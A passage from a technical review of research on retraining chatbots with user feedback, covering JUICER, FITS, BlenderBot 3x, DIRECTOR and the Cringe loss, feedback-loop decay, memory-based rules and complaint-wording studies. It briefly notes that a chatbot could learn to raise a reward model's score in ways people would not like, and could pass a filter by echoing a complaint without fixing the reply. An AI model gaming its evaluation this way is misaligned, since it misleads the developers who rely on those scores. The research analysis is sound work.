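1 − 0.75ᵏ.

This is 76% for five candidates, 94% for ten, and practically 100% for 60. Real candidates for the same reply resemble each other, so 60 of them are equivalent to far fewer independent attempts. But a corrector that produced mostly bad replies could still come close to JUICER's pass rate of 99.4%, so that rate is weak evidence that the corrections are good.

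Choosing the highest-scoring of 60 candidates also favours those that the classifier overrates. A fluent reply with a wrong fact may score higher than a plainer, correct one, because the classifier has little to check the fact against without search results or a user's reaction. The classifier also doesn't receive the complaint when it scores a candidate. In the fruit conversation, a pleasant remark about the colour of watermelons could score higher than a suggestion for a fruit drink, although the user had asked about drinks.

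### Filtering out complaints that are hard to use

JUICER's standard version doesn't train on every correction that passes. It first tries to exclude complaints that are too vague to act on, such as "You are talking nonsense!" Shi and colleagues estimate how usable a complaint is by comparing it with the chatbot's next reply in the recorded conversation. They use Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers (a vector) so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. For a complaint with vector u and a next reply with vector v, the cosine similarity is

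cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. A high value suggests that the chatbot understood the complaint and acted on it, so Shi and colleagues call the case "correctable" and keep it. They chose the cutoff using the validation set. About 62% of cases passed, leaving roughly 10,500 generated corrections, more than seven times the number of gold corrections in the 20% sample.

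The filter does not check the correction itself. It relies on the assumption that if the chatbot's next reply resembled the complaint, the corrector also understood the complaint. In FITS, the worker who complained also wrote a third of those next replies, so the two texts may be similar only because one person wrote both. On a public service, a chatbot could score well by repeating the complaint in an apology ("I'm sorry that I changed the subject from fruit") without fixing anything. If the user leaves after complaining, there may be no next reply to compare.

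The filter raised the retrained dialogue model's F1 slightly on new topics, from 18.0 to 18.5, but lowered it slightly on familiar ones, from 16.4 to 16.2. A more direct filter could check whether the corrected reply addresses the complaint, regardless of what the chatbot said next.

### Where the new information comes from

Shi and colleagues print corrections for eight bad replies, four of them from FITS. In one FITS conversation, a worker asked which two sides fought in the Wars of the Roses. The chatbot answered that the English had fought the French and won. The worker wrote that this looked wrong and that the search results were different. The corrector rightly named the houses of York and Lancaster and added that both belonged to the Plantagenet family.

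The worker had supplied none of these names. But the corrector also had search results, and Shi and colleagues evaluated it with the reference results from FITS instead of a fresh web search. The names most likely came from those results, although the model could also have learned them in its original training. Another correction also suggests this. When asked what supplies a diaper change requires, the corrector begins by telling the user to bring them "to the diapering area", which reads like a line from a childcare website. In the history example, the worker said the answer was wrong and hinted at where to look. Ordinary users often can't see what a chatbot found in its search, so many could say only that the answer was wrong.

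In another example, the chatbot correctly named Hello Kitty's twin sister, Mimmy, but in a clipped phrase. The worker asked for something more conversational and wrote out a full sentence to use instead. The corrector did not copy that sentence. Its reply kept the name, left out that the sisters are twins, and added a comment that it was funny how alike they looked and a question about whether the user liked Mimmy. Everything useful in this correction was already in the conversation, so for complaints like this one, a developer could simply extract the user's suggested wording. This would avoid the risk of the corrector adding things nobody asked for.

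The corrector is least reliable when neither the complaint nor a good source contains the answer. In a public BlenderBot 3 conversation about making the best pizza, the chatbot mentioned a pizza trade show in Las Vegas, and the user complained that this didn't explain how to make one. One of the two corrections recommends fresh ingredients and then claims that "the best sauce is fresh basil". The user had given no cooking advice, so the model had to find some elsewhere. Training the dialogue model on this correction would teach it to stay on the subject, but would also teach it the mistake about basil.

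Complaints about topic, tone or length often contain most of what a corrector needs. Complaints about facts usually don't, so the correction's accuracy depends on the search results or the model's own knowledge. Shi and colleagues don't count how many corrections fixed the fault the user named. F1 doesn't measure this, because a correction can share many words with the reference and still get the crucial one wrong.

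Users may also leave a reply's main fault out of their next message. *ThoughtTrace*, a study in which people recorded their private reactions while they chatted, describes a nervous traveller preparing for a conference abroad. The assistant offers a packing and travel checklist. The traveller privately notes that it is generic and ignores the conference, but in the next message asks only for a structured breakdown. A corrector working from that message could reorganise the checklist and still leave out the conference.

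### Prompting a model instead of training a corrector

A large language model may be able to correct replies without special training. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tried this on summaries of Reddit posts. They wrote comments on 100 summaries and instructed a GPT-3 model with about 175 billion parameters to revise each summary using its comment. The model produced 20 revisions for each summary, and the researchers kept the one whose vector representation was most similar to the comment's, reasoning that comments often describe the improved text.

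Human evaluators preferred the chosen revisions to the original summaries 67% of the time. The revisions included at least one point from the comment in 72% of cases, compared with 15% when the model revised without seeing the comment. There is no such count for JUICER, so the evidence that the model used the feedback is stronger here. Selecting revisions that reflect the comment can still let through badly written ones, while JUICER's classifier favours replies that look good even if they ignore the complaint. A developer could require a candidate to pass both tests.

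Larger models were much better at using feedback. Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The largest model succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a model with about 6.7 billion parameters and 1.1% for one with 1.3 billion. The follow-up paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), likewise reports that only the largest models could use the feedback often enough to matter.

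Shi and colleagues adapted this method as a baseline for JUICER, but used the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 2 as the prompted corrector to match the size of their own corrector. They made the baseline stronger in one respect by having it correct every bad reply instead of 100. The dialogue model retrained on these corrections scored an F1 of 15.2 on new topics, about the same as BlenderBot 2 without retraining (15.3). JUICER without its filter, the closest comparison, scored 18.0.

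This result shows little about prompting in general. Scheurer's results suggest that a model of that size could hardly follow a correction at all. BlenderBot 2 was also the weaker starting point even when Shi and colleagues trained it as a corrector. In addition, JUICER's dialogue model learned from gold corrections and good replies as well as from generated corrections. The experiment supports training a corrector when only a small model of that period is available. It doesn't show whether JUICER's corrector would have beaten a prompted model with 175 billion parameters.

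Prompting has since become practical with much smaller models. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model, to rewrite replies in line with users' follow-up messages. The messages come from WildChat, where GPT-4o classified 26.5% of user messages as new attempts with feedback. That category includes requests such as "Could you provide more details?", so many of these messages ask for a change without calling the reply bad.

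Jin and colleagues use a reward model to score both the original reply and the rewrite, and discard the rewrite if it scores lower. The model also receives a summary of the user's preferences from earlier conversations. In JUICER, a comparison like this would keep some good replies from being replaced when the classifier flags them by mistake, provided the reward model scores the better reply higher. Jin and colleagues also filter for overall quality, and found filtering essential for learning from such noisy conversations.

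Unlike JUICER's data, theirs pairs users' feedback with replies those users never saw. To avoid training a Llama model on ChatGPT's output, they kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama write new replies to fit the surrounding conversation. A complaint that ChatGPT's answer was too long may now follow a short answer by Llama, and a corrector that follows the complaint would make that answer even shorter.

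Jin and colleagues had no real conversations for mathematics, so they simulated the users. They sampled 10,000 incorrect solutions in which human annotators had marked the faulty steps. The simulated user pointed to the faulty step ("Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error") but never gave the correct one, so the model had to work it out. After training on the rewrites, the model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Feedback can therefore help without giving any of the correct answer, at least when it correctly locates the mistake and the model can fix it. However, the simulated users always responded to real errors, because the annotators had already found them.

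## Retraining on corrected, approved and rejected replies

After the classifier and the reply corrector have run, every reply in the saved conversations is labeled good or bad, and many of the bad ones have a replacement. The simplest way to use these replies is to train the dialogue model by imitation. Given the conversation up to the user's last message, the model learns to produce the good or corrected reply, with the same token-by-token loss as the corrector. It doesn't receive the bad reply or the complaint, because it has to give the better answer before anyone complains. In the fruit conversation, it would learn to answer the remark about watermelons with something about fruit drinks.

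A second use is to have the model predict the feedback itself, as the self-feeding chatbot of Hancock and colleagues did with users' answers about what it should have said. A special marker kept these answers apart from ordinary replies, so that the chatbot would not start giving its users instructions. Training reduced a weighted sum of the two losses,

L = L_reply + λ L_feedback,

where λ sets how much the side task counts. Nearly half of the answers would have made no sense as replies, such as "tell me what your favorite breakfast food is". But a model can only predict that instruction if it has grasped that the user was asking about breakfast, and it needs the same understanding to reply well.

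Neither use directly trains the model to avoid the Harry Styles reply. That requires a training method that lowers the probability of bad replies. Meta's experiments used two such methods, DIRECTOR and the Cringe loss.

### DIRECTOR and the Cringe loss

A language model ends in a layer, called a head, that gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *Director*, added a second head to the same model. It estimates, for every possible next token, the probability that the token belongs to a good reply. Both heads learn from good replies, but only the second learns from bad ones. When the model writes, it multiplies the two estimates:

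P(xₜ) = P_LM(xₜ) × P_good(xₜ)^γ / Z.

Both probabilities depend on the conversation and on the reply so far. The exponent γ sets the second head's influence. Dividing by Z, the sum of the products over all tokens, makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose the chatbot has written "I like watermelons too!" and only two tokens are plausible next. "Have" leads to the question about Harry Styles, and "They" leads to a remark about the fruit. The language-model head gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The second head has learned from similar conversations that an abrupt question is often a mistake, so it gives them 0.2 and 0.9. With γ = 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.36. Dividing each by their sum, 0.48, gives final probabilities of 25% for "Have" and 75% for "They". With γ = 2, "Have" falls to about 7%.

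The Cringe loss, which Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The CRINGE Loss*, needs no second head. It changes only the training. For each token of a bad reply, the method draws an alternative from the tokens that the model itself currently ranks highest, leaving out the bad one. If s⁻ is the model's score for the bad token and s* its score for the alternative, the loss is

L_Cringe = −Σₜ log [ exp(s*ₜ) / ( exp(s*ₜ) + exp(s⁻ₜ) ) ].

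The model turns each token's score s into a probability proportional to exp(s). Training multiplies this loss by a weight and adds it to the ordinary loss on good replies.

In the same example, "Have" is the bad token, and the method draws "They" as the alternative. The fraction is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4, so the loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. Training lowers the score of "Have" and raises that of "They". Once "Have" is down to 25% and "They" is up to 75%, the loss is 0.29. Training changes each score in proportion to the bad token's share of the pair, which has dropped from 0.6 to 0.25. It therefore hardly lowers the score of a token that is already unlikely.

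Nobody checks whether the alternative is good. If the method had drawn "Do" as the first word of "Do you like pop music?", training would have made another change of subject more likely. Xu and colleagues met a related problem when they tried to make a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 safer. They added unsafe replies to its training as bad examples only, and the share of its replies that their reward model classified as good fell from 90.4% to 71.3%. The chatbot often produced incoherent text, probably because it had too few examples of what to say about sensitive subjects.

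The model did much better when it was also taught a response for those situations, which named the sensitive topic and suggested talking about something else. To stop the model from overusing this response, the training treated it as a bad example in harmless conversations. The share of good replies returned to 90.4%, and the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations rose from 59.8% to 99.6%, according to an automatic safety classifier. This is an argument for correcting bad replies as well as penalising them, since the correction gives the model something to say instead.

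Both methods also penalise the harmless parts of a bad reply, such as "I like watermelons too!" Shi and colleagues therefore tried their variant of DIRECTOR that does not penalise shared tokens on the dialogue model as well as on the corrector.

### JUICER's results in conversation

In conversation with crowdworkers, the retrained versions of BlenderBot 2 scored as follows.

| Training | Good replies | Final score (of 5) |
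|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2, no retraining | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| Gold corrections from the 20% sample | 39.4% | 2.89 |
| JUICER | 41.9% | 3.06 |
| JUICER with DIRECTOR | 45.5% | 3.34 |
| JUICER with DIRECTOR, shared tokens spared | 47.8% | 3.25 |
| Best method with all the labels | 47.0% | 3.38 |

With DIRECTOR, JUICER came within 1.5 points of the best method that had every label in FITS, and the variant that spares shared tokens scored slightly higher than that method. Shi and colleagues conclude that JUICER gets most of the possible benefit from the unlabelled conversations. That seems fair for the share of good replies, though even the best of these chatbots gave a bad reply more than half the time.

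The share of replies that crowdworkers marked as good rose by 12.3 points, from 33.2% to 45.5%. Half of that improvement came from the 1,376 gold corrections. The automatically labelled and corrected replies added 2.5 points, and DIRECTOR added the other 3.6. Crowdworkers did not evaluate a version with the newly labelled good replies but without the generated corrections, so the reply corrector's share of the 2.5 points is unknown. The filter for usable complaints made little difference to the crowdworkers' ratings. Without it, they marked 41.4% of replies as good.

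The final scores are less encouraging. JUICER without DIRECTOR scored 3.06, no better than the untrained model's 3.09, and the version trained only on gold corrections scored lower than both despite its additional good replies. Shi and colleagues don't explain this, but one possibility is that people judge a conversation by its worst moments. That would also fit the fact that scores rose once DIRECTOR taught the model what to avoid.

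The automatic measures raise another doubt. The simple baseline that trains on gold corrections alone reached at least JUICER's F1 with only 5% of them, or about 340 examples:

| Training | F1: validation / familiar topics / new topics | Perplexity, same order |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of gold corrections | 16.8 / 16.6 / 18.9 | 9.5 / 9.3 / 8.5 |
| 20% of gold corrections | 16.2 / 15.6 / 17.9 | 9.1 / 8.9 / 8.4 |
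| JUICER without generated corrections | 15.7 / 15.8 / 17.9 | 9.0 / 8.8 / 8.2 |
| JUICER | 16.7 / 16.2 / 18.5 | 8.5 / 8.4 / 8.0 |

Training on 340 corrections probably didn't make a better chatbot than training on 1,376. More likely, F1 can vary by up to a point between training runs for reasons unrelated to quality. The generated corrections raised JUICER's F1 by no more than that, between 0.4 and 1.0 points. Perplexity is better evidence because it falls steadily down the table, and it favours JUICER on all three test sets. Crowdworkers never talked to the 5% model, so it isn't clear how much of JUICER's advantage in conversation could have come from a few hundred corrections.

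### Which feedback helps when every reply has a label

In the FITS paper, Xu and colleagues compare the kinds of feedback when none of it is missing. They retrained BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, another Meta chatbot of about the same size, which writes out the relevant fact from its search results before replying. The percentages are again the share of replies that crowdworkers judged good while talking with the chatbots.

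| Feedback and method | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Ratings, used to choose among candidate replies | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Ratings, reward-based learning | 36.4% | not tested |
| Free-form feedback, predicted as a side task | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Ratings, with DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Gold corrections | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrected queries, chosen passages and gold corrections | 42.0% | 56.7% |
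| The same, with ratings and DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

In reward-based learning, the chatbot generates several replies to each message and trains on the one that a satisfaction classifier rates highest. A chatbot can also use the same classifier during a conversation to choose which reply to send, without any retraining.

Gold corrections helped BlenderBot 2 more than ratings or complaints did, but for SeeKeR, ratings used with DIRECTOR worked better than gold corrections. The most useful kind of feedback therefore depends on the chatbot, and a developer who can collect only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is not necessarily much worse off. Both chatbots did best when corrections and ratings were combined. The choice of chatbot mattered more than any feedback, since SeeKeR without feedback did better than BlenderBot 2 with all of it.

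Predicting complaints as a side task seems to help only when there are many of them. With all the complaints, it raised BlenderBot 2's validation F1 from 14.4 to 15.5. When Shi and colleagues used only the 20% sample, F1 fell to 13.1. JUICER's 41.9% is well above the side task's 37.0%, which suggests that complaints are more useful for rewriting replies than as something to predict. The comparison is uneven, though, because JUICER also had 1,376 gold corrections.

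Feedback on a small chatbot can also help a larger one. BlenderBot 3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained partly on corrections from FITS. Crowdworkers marked 64.8% of its replies as good, compared with 43.0% for a general language model of the same size that was given only a few examples. BlenderBot 3 was also trained on other conversations, so FITS accounts for only part of the difference.

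### BlenderBot 3x: extending the public's ratings

BlenderBot 3x is BlenderBot 3 retrained on its conversations with the public. Xu and colleagues used the ratings and the reasons that users picked from the menu, but not the written complaints. They therefore tested two parts of the process on real users, extending sparse labels and penalising bad replies, but not reply correction.

The first comparison of methods used the 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot. Users had supplied about 94,000 usable ratings across some 2.8 million replies. One experiment trained the chatbot on the rated replies alone. Another trained a reward model on the same ratings and used it to label the unrated replies, so that the chatbot could learn from those too. A third used a fuller reward model, which had also learned from about 23,000 crowdworker judgements and from existing safety datasets. The table gives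 the share of the chatbot's new replies that the fuller reward model classified as good, and the F1 overlap with replies written by members of the research lab.

| Training material from the deployment | Judged good | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (BlenderBot 3) | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| All chatbot replies, unsorted | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Replies rated by users | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Labels from a model trained on those ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
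| Labels from the fuller reward model, good replies only | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| Labels from the fuller reward model, good and bad replies | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

The third and fourth rows are the cleanest available test of extending sparse labels. They use the same chatbot, conversations, ratings and Cringe loss, and differ only in whether a reward model extends the ratings to other replies. Extending them raised the share of good replies by 4.4 points and F1 by 1.6 points. Training on the raw ratings gave a lower F1 than not retraining. The reward model covers more replies and can also average out careless or odd ratings.

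The first column's weakness is that its scores come from the same reward model that labelled the training material in the last three rows. A chatbot can learn to raise its score from that model in ways that people would not notice or like. The F1 column avoids this problem and supports the main comparison. However, penalising bad replies made almost no difference to the reward model's scores (90.3% against 90.4%), while it raised F1 by 0.8. For the second round, the paper's table gives 94.5% but its text gives 90.4%, apparently copied from the first round.

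Crowdworkers judged the full-sized chatbot, which went through three rounds of training. In each new round, it generated fresh replies, the reward model labelled them, and training continued on those labels too. The crowdworkers read replies to 213 harmless conversations with the public. They considered 85.3% of the original BlenderBot 3's replies good, then 88.7% after one round, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three. The extra rounds alone may not explain the later gains, because the researchers also improved the procedure. They added rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation, and required the reward model to be at least 80% sure of a label.

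These crowdworkers followed the same instructions as those whose judgements had trained the reward model, so their judgements may favour the new version. Members of the public, who provided a more independent check, liked 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's replies, compared with 2.12% for its predecessor, and disliked 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. Among rated replies, the share of likes rose from 57% to 71%. If the 957 conversations in the sample were as long as the earlier ones and split evenly between the two versions, the increase in likes is too large to be chance, but the decrease in dislikes could be due to chance.

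### Training on one's own replies

A chatbot that imitates its own approved replies might become more confident in its mistakes. Hancock and colleagues observed this in 2019 when they measured how often the self-feeding chatbot could pick a person's actual reply from a list of 20, where guessing gives 5%. After training on 20,000 messages from conversations between people, it chose correctly 30.3% of the time. Adding about 33,000 of its own replies reduced this to 19.3%. When the researchers kept only replies that the satisfaction classifier had approved, accuracy still fell to 22.7%. With 131,000 human messages instead of 20,000, adding the filtered replies lowered accuracy less, from 44.7% to 40.4%.

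The researchers also tried to train a classifier to recognise really good replies, but at best 70% of its picks were right. Complaints are easier to recognise because they resemble one another. A good reply looks like normal conversation, so a classifier has to more or less learn to converse before it can recognise one.

Material from users had the opposite effect, whether it was satisfied users' messages or dissatisfied users' feedback answers.

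| Added training material | Accuracy, 20,000 human messages | Accuracy, 131,000 human messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| 20,000 feedback answers | 35.0% | 45.4% |
| 60,000 feedback answers | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| 60,000 of each | 39.7% | 46.3% |

Each feedback answer helped the chatbot improve about as much as three messages from satisfied users, probably because the feedback concerned a mistake the chatbot had just made, while the satisfied users' messages came from situations it could already handle. The gains were much smaller when the chatbot had plenty of other training data.

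A chatbot can learn small talk by imitating its users because both sides do the same thing. Imitation suits an assistant less well because users ask for things, such as recipes, and the assistant provides them. When Xu and colleagues added the public's messages to BlenderBot 3's training as replies to imitate, the share of its replies judged good fell to 79.0%. Many of those messages were also rude or nonsensical.

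JUICER and BlenderBot 3x both trained on chatbot replies and improved, which seems to contradict the 2019 result. Part of the explanation is that the self-feeding chatbot chose each reply from about 128,000 sentences written by people instead of writing its own. It could learn only which sentence suits which conversation, and its choices were often wrong. Later chatbots were also better to begin with. About half of the replies in FITS were good, and 83% of BlenderBot 3's were, so even a mediocre filter leaves mostly good examples. Adding all of BlenderBot 3's replies unsorted did no measurable harm.

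Some of the later chatbots also learned from a stronger one. The conversations in FITS came from several chatbots, including SeeKeR, whose replies were good far more often than BlenderBot 2's. Some of the approved replies that JUICER used to train BlenderBot 2 were therefore SeeKeR's. Xu and colleagues describe the public BlenderBot 3 as the 175-billion-parameter version, so the 3-billion-parameter model in their comparison was largely imitating a much larger one.

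Reward-based learning in FITS is closer to the 2019 experiment, because BlenderBot 2 trained only on replies it had generated itself. Good replies rose from 33.2% to 36.4%, but the final score fell from 3.09 to 2.83 and F1 on familiar topics from 14.7 to 14.2. The full-sized BlenderBot 3x, however, improved by training on its own replies with a reward model trained on thousands of human judgements. This suggests that selecting from a chatbot's own output can help, provided that the selection uses information the chatbot lacks.

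### Repeated retraining and decay

A deployed chatbot could in principle keep collecting feedback and retraining indefinitely, and some evidence suggests that new rounds help. Hancock and colleagues compared two ways of collecting 40,000 feedback answers. When they retrained the chatbot after the first 20,000, so that the rest concerned its remaining mistakes, its accuracy was 37.1%, compared with 36.7% when one version collected them all. The difference is small but statistically significant. Fresher messages from satisfied users made no difference. In FITS, SeeKeR's validation F1 rose from 19.3 to 20.1 when it trained on a second collection of conversations, but that collection was also nearly twice as large.

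None of these experiments went beyond three rounds. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes an experiment with many more. Each day, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters handled 30 requests in a simulated online shop, and a simulated shopper reacted to each attempt. Each night, the model trained on the attempts that some judge had accepted as successes. This training changed only an adapter, a small set of added parameters. Each morning, a test on 50 other requests scored the model from 0 to 100.

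The model's score started at about 13. When the judge was given the true outcome, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its score rose almost as fast, averaging 55 on day 7, but fell to 27 by day 14. Giving it the shopper's words as well did not prevent the decline. Five such runs lasted a year. Their scores peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to their starting level by day 14 and ended at 5, so an evaluation that stopped after six rounds would have shown only the improvement.

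Four adapter designs all led to a decline, so the cause was probably the selection of training examples. Each failure that the judge accepts makes the model a little worse, and a worse model produces more failures. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among the accepted attempts tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81).

The remedy tested was a separate judge model that reads only the user's reactions and never changes, so retraining the shopping model can't corrupt it. In one version, three of five runs collapsed after the first night, when the judge mistook one to three polite farewells ("thank you so much for trying") for approval. Another version first checks whether the user gave a clear verdict. With it, four of five runs performed nearly as well as those with a perfect judge for two weeks, but then they declined too, and by day 60 they were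 no better than runs in which the shopping model judged itself. Few failures had entered the training data, but clear verdicts were rare, so the shopping model had too few new examples to keep what it had learned.

The model also learned something very narrow. The share of exam tasks in which it bought something rose from 19% at first to 99% under the perfect judge, but the products it bought matched the requests no better than before. A collapse meant that it had stopped buying. A chatbot that learns many things from many users might decline more slowly, or in ways that are harder to notice. The shoppers were simulated and the model was tiny, so the timing is weak evidence about a large service. More generally, a developer should keep testing each new version against human judgements made outside the training loop, as Xu and colleagues did after each of their three rounds.

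### Keeping feedback in memory instead

Retraining is expensive, can make a model forget other skills, and requires new safety tests each time. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) leave the model unchanged and store what it learns as text. After each task, the model receives feedback and writes a short rule in the form "when this happens, do that". It can search these rules in later tasks. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.

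The experiment used a banking benchmark with 97 tasks, in which the model talks to a simulated customer and has to follow rules scattered over about 700 documents. The model attempted each task four times. Without memory, its success rate could not improve from one attempt to the next. When Mistral Large, a model that companies can run themselves, had memory and was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, it succeeded 1.6 times as often as without memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. For Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model from Anthropic, such corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

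Because the rules are plain text, one model can use another's. Mistral Large gained 22 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 5's rules, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained about 7 with Mistral's. A developer can also read the rules and delete any that are wrong, which is practically impossible with a change that training has spread over billions of parameters.

The conditions were favourable, however, because the feedback came from the benchmark's own grader, which had the right answer, and the model then retried exactly the same task. Users' complaints are less reliable, and the next user's request is rarely identical. Even with these advantages, of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved only 22 at least once with corrections.

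Memory seems best suited to specific facts and procedures, such as the steps for replacing a lost bank card, because the chatbot is likely to retrieve the right rule when a later request needs it. Addressing the complaint about Harry Styles requires a general habit of staying on the subject. A chatbot relying on memory would need to retrieve that rule in almost every conversation, whereas a retrained model would have the habit without retrieving anything.

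## How much the wording of a complaint adds

A thumbs-down and a written complaint both show that a reply failed. The wording of the complaint is worth using only if it leads to better replies than knowing only that the reply failed. WildReward turns each complaint into a score and discards the wording. JUICER's corrector uses the wording, but lost only two or three points of F1 without it. Researchers who work with real chat logs disagree about how much more using the wording can improve replies.

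### What users put into their feedback

Hancock and colleagues' self-feeding chatbot asked dissatisfied users what it should have said. The users' answers fell into four groups, shown here with invented examples from the fruit conversation.

| Kind of answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim reply | 53% | "Watermelon juice is my favourite." |
| Suggestion that contains a reply | 24.5% | "You could say that you like watermelon juice." |
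| Instruction | 14.5% | "Talk about fruit drinks." |
| List of options | 8% | "Say you like juice, or ask me for a recipe." |

All of these answers help to describe the right reply, because the chatbot had asked for exactly that. People who complain unprompted usually say less. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for unprompted feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of them read 300 conversations and set aside those that were offensive or not in English. The remaining 223 included 77 with feedback, 101 instances in all:

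| What the user did | Instances |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for something the reply should have made clear | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and said how to correct it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without a correction | 13 |
| Praised the reply | 9 |

Only 18 of the 101 stated a correction. A rephrased request may also contain a correction, but a developer has to compare it with the original request to find out. Feedback of any kind seems to have become more common. Earlier annotators found only 11 instances of feedback in 100 conversations with the 2019 chatbot, although it made 48 errors.

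### Collecting feedback from a million conversations

To collect feedback at scale, Don-Yehiya and colleagues described the five categories to Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, and had it extract matching passages. On the conversations they had read themselves, 58 of the 134 passages it returned were correct (43%), and it missed 43 of the 101 real instances. From the 334,319 conversations long enough to contain feedback, it extracted 173,859 examples, with about fifteen negative ones for every positive one.

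They then fine-tuned three models on about 8,400 replies that users had praised. A human evaluator preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original's 69% of the time for the smallest model, 81.5% for the middle one and 77% for the largest. The original models were weak baselines because they had learned to continue text but not to answer requests. Fine-tuning on random chats produced most of the same improvement. With GPT-4 as the judge, the largest model beat its original 75% of the time after training on random chats and 78% after training on praised replies.

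Adding replies that users had criticised, as examples to avoid, raised the figure to 79%. The training used whether users approved of a reply, but not what they wrote about it, so the result supports collecting feedback from chat logs but does not show that the wording is useful.

### Rewriting with and without the complaint

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference, November 2025), Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi directly tested how much the wording of a complaint adds. They took 1,000 exchanges each from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many users were evaluating models, and WildChat, where users brought everyday tasks. A language model had detected a complaint in every exchange.

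GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in the logs, then answered the original request twice, once with only the request and once with the bad reply and the complaint as well. A reward model compared the two answers. The table shows how often the answer written with the complaint won.

| What the reward model received | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the complaint | 48% | 44% |
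| The request only | 19% | 9% |

Even when the reward model had the complaint, answers based on the complaint did no better than answers written from scratch. But the model that wrote them was also given a weaker model's bad reply, and may have kept too much of it. A fairer test would supply the bad reply in both cases, so that only the complaint differed.

Liu and colleagues also trained two models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral, using GPT-4o-mini's answers to 20,000 conversations in each training run. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex questions from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers. The first number in each cell is for Vicuna and the second is for Mistral.

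| Training material | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 / 3.09 | 26.0 / −19.0 |
| LMSYS, random requests, answered from scratch | 6.37 / 6.02 | 28.9 / 49.0 |
| LMSYS, requests that led to complaints, answered from scratch | 6.53 / 5.87 | 28.7 / 49.0 |
| The same requests, answered with the complaint | 6.68 / 5.86 | 24.5 / 41.5 |
| WildChat, random requests, answered from scratch | 6.19 / 5.96 | 28.7 / 56.2 |
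| WildChat, requests that led to complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 / 5.77 | 28.0 / 51.7 |
| The same requests, answered with the complaint | 6.86 / 6.32 | 23.4 / 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, using the complaint improved three of the four results and left the fourth unchanged. On WildBench, it made all four worse, by 4 to 20 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may then follow the instructions less closely.

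The choice of conversations may also have contributed. On conversations the researchers had fully annotated, only 61% of the messages their detector flagged as feedback were feedback. When the detector also had to separate praise from criticism, only 30% of the messages it labelled negative were negative. If the training data had a similar error rate, many of the supposed complaints would have been new requests. Working a new request into the answer to an old one generally makes that answer worse.

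### The reply of September 2026

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya and colleagues isolated the effect of the complaint by having a model revise the same bad reply with and without it. They did this with a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B.

They tested both on 1,000 real complaints, keeping only those that seemed to apply to all users. They also built 2,000 artificial cases from good answers to hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. A language model put one error into each answer, such as a swapped name or a missing condition. It also wrote the three kinds of complaint described at the start of the report, from a bare "Wrong." to an explanation of the fix. The table shows how often the revision solved the problem, as judged by a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

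| What the model received | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial case, bad reply only | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| … and a statement that it was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| … and what was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| … and how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| Real case, bad reply only | 70% | 26% |
| … and the user's complaint | 89% | 53% |

In the artificial cases, telling either model only that its reply was wrong produced about a third of the full benefit, and details about the failure produced the rest. This probably underestimates the effect of the bare statement, because the instructions for revising without a complaint already included looking for gaps and inaccuracies.

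The figures for real complaints are less reliable than those for artificial ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the complaint and checked whether the revision did what the user asked, which favours revisions based on that complaint. In the artificial cases, doing what the user asked also corrects the error. A real user can be mistaken, or can write only "that's wrong", which gives the checker nothing to verify. Human annotators agreed well with the checker on the artificial cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa), but kappa was only 0.24 on 63 real cases. The real cases therefore show that models act on complaints, but are much weaker evidence that the replies improved.

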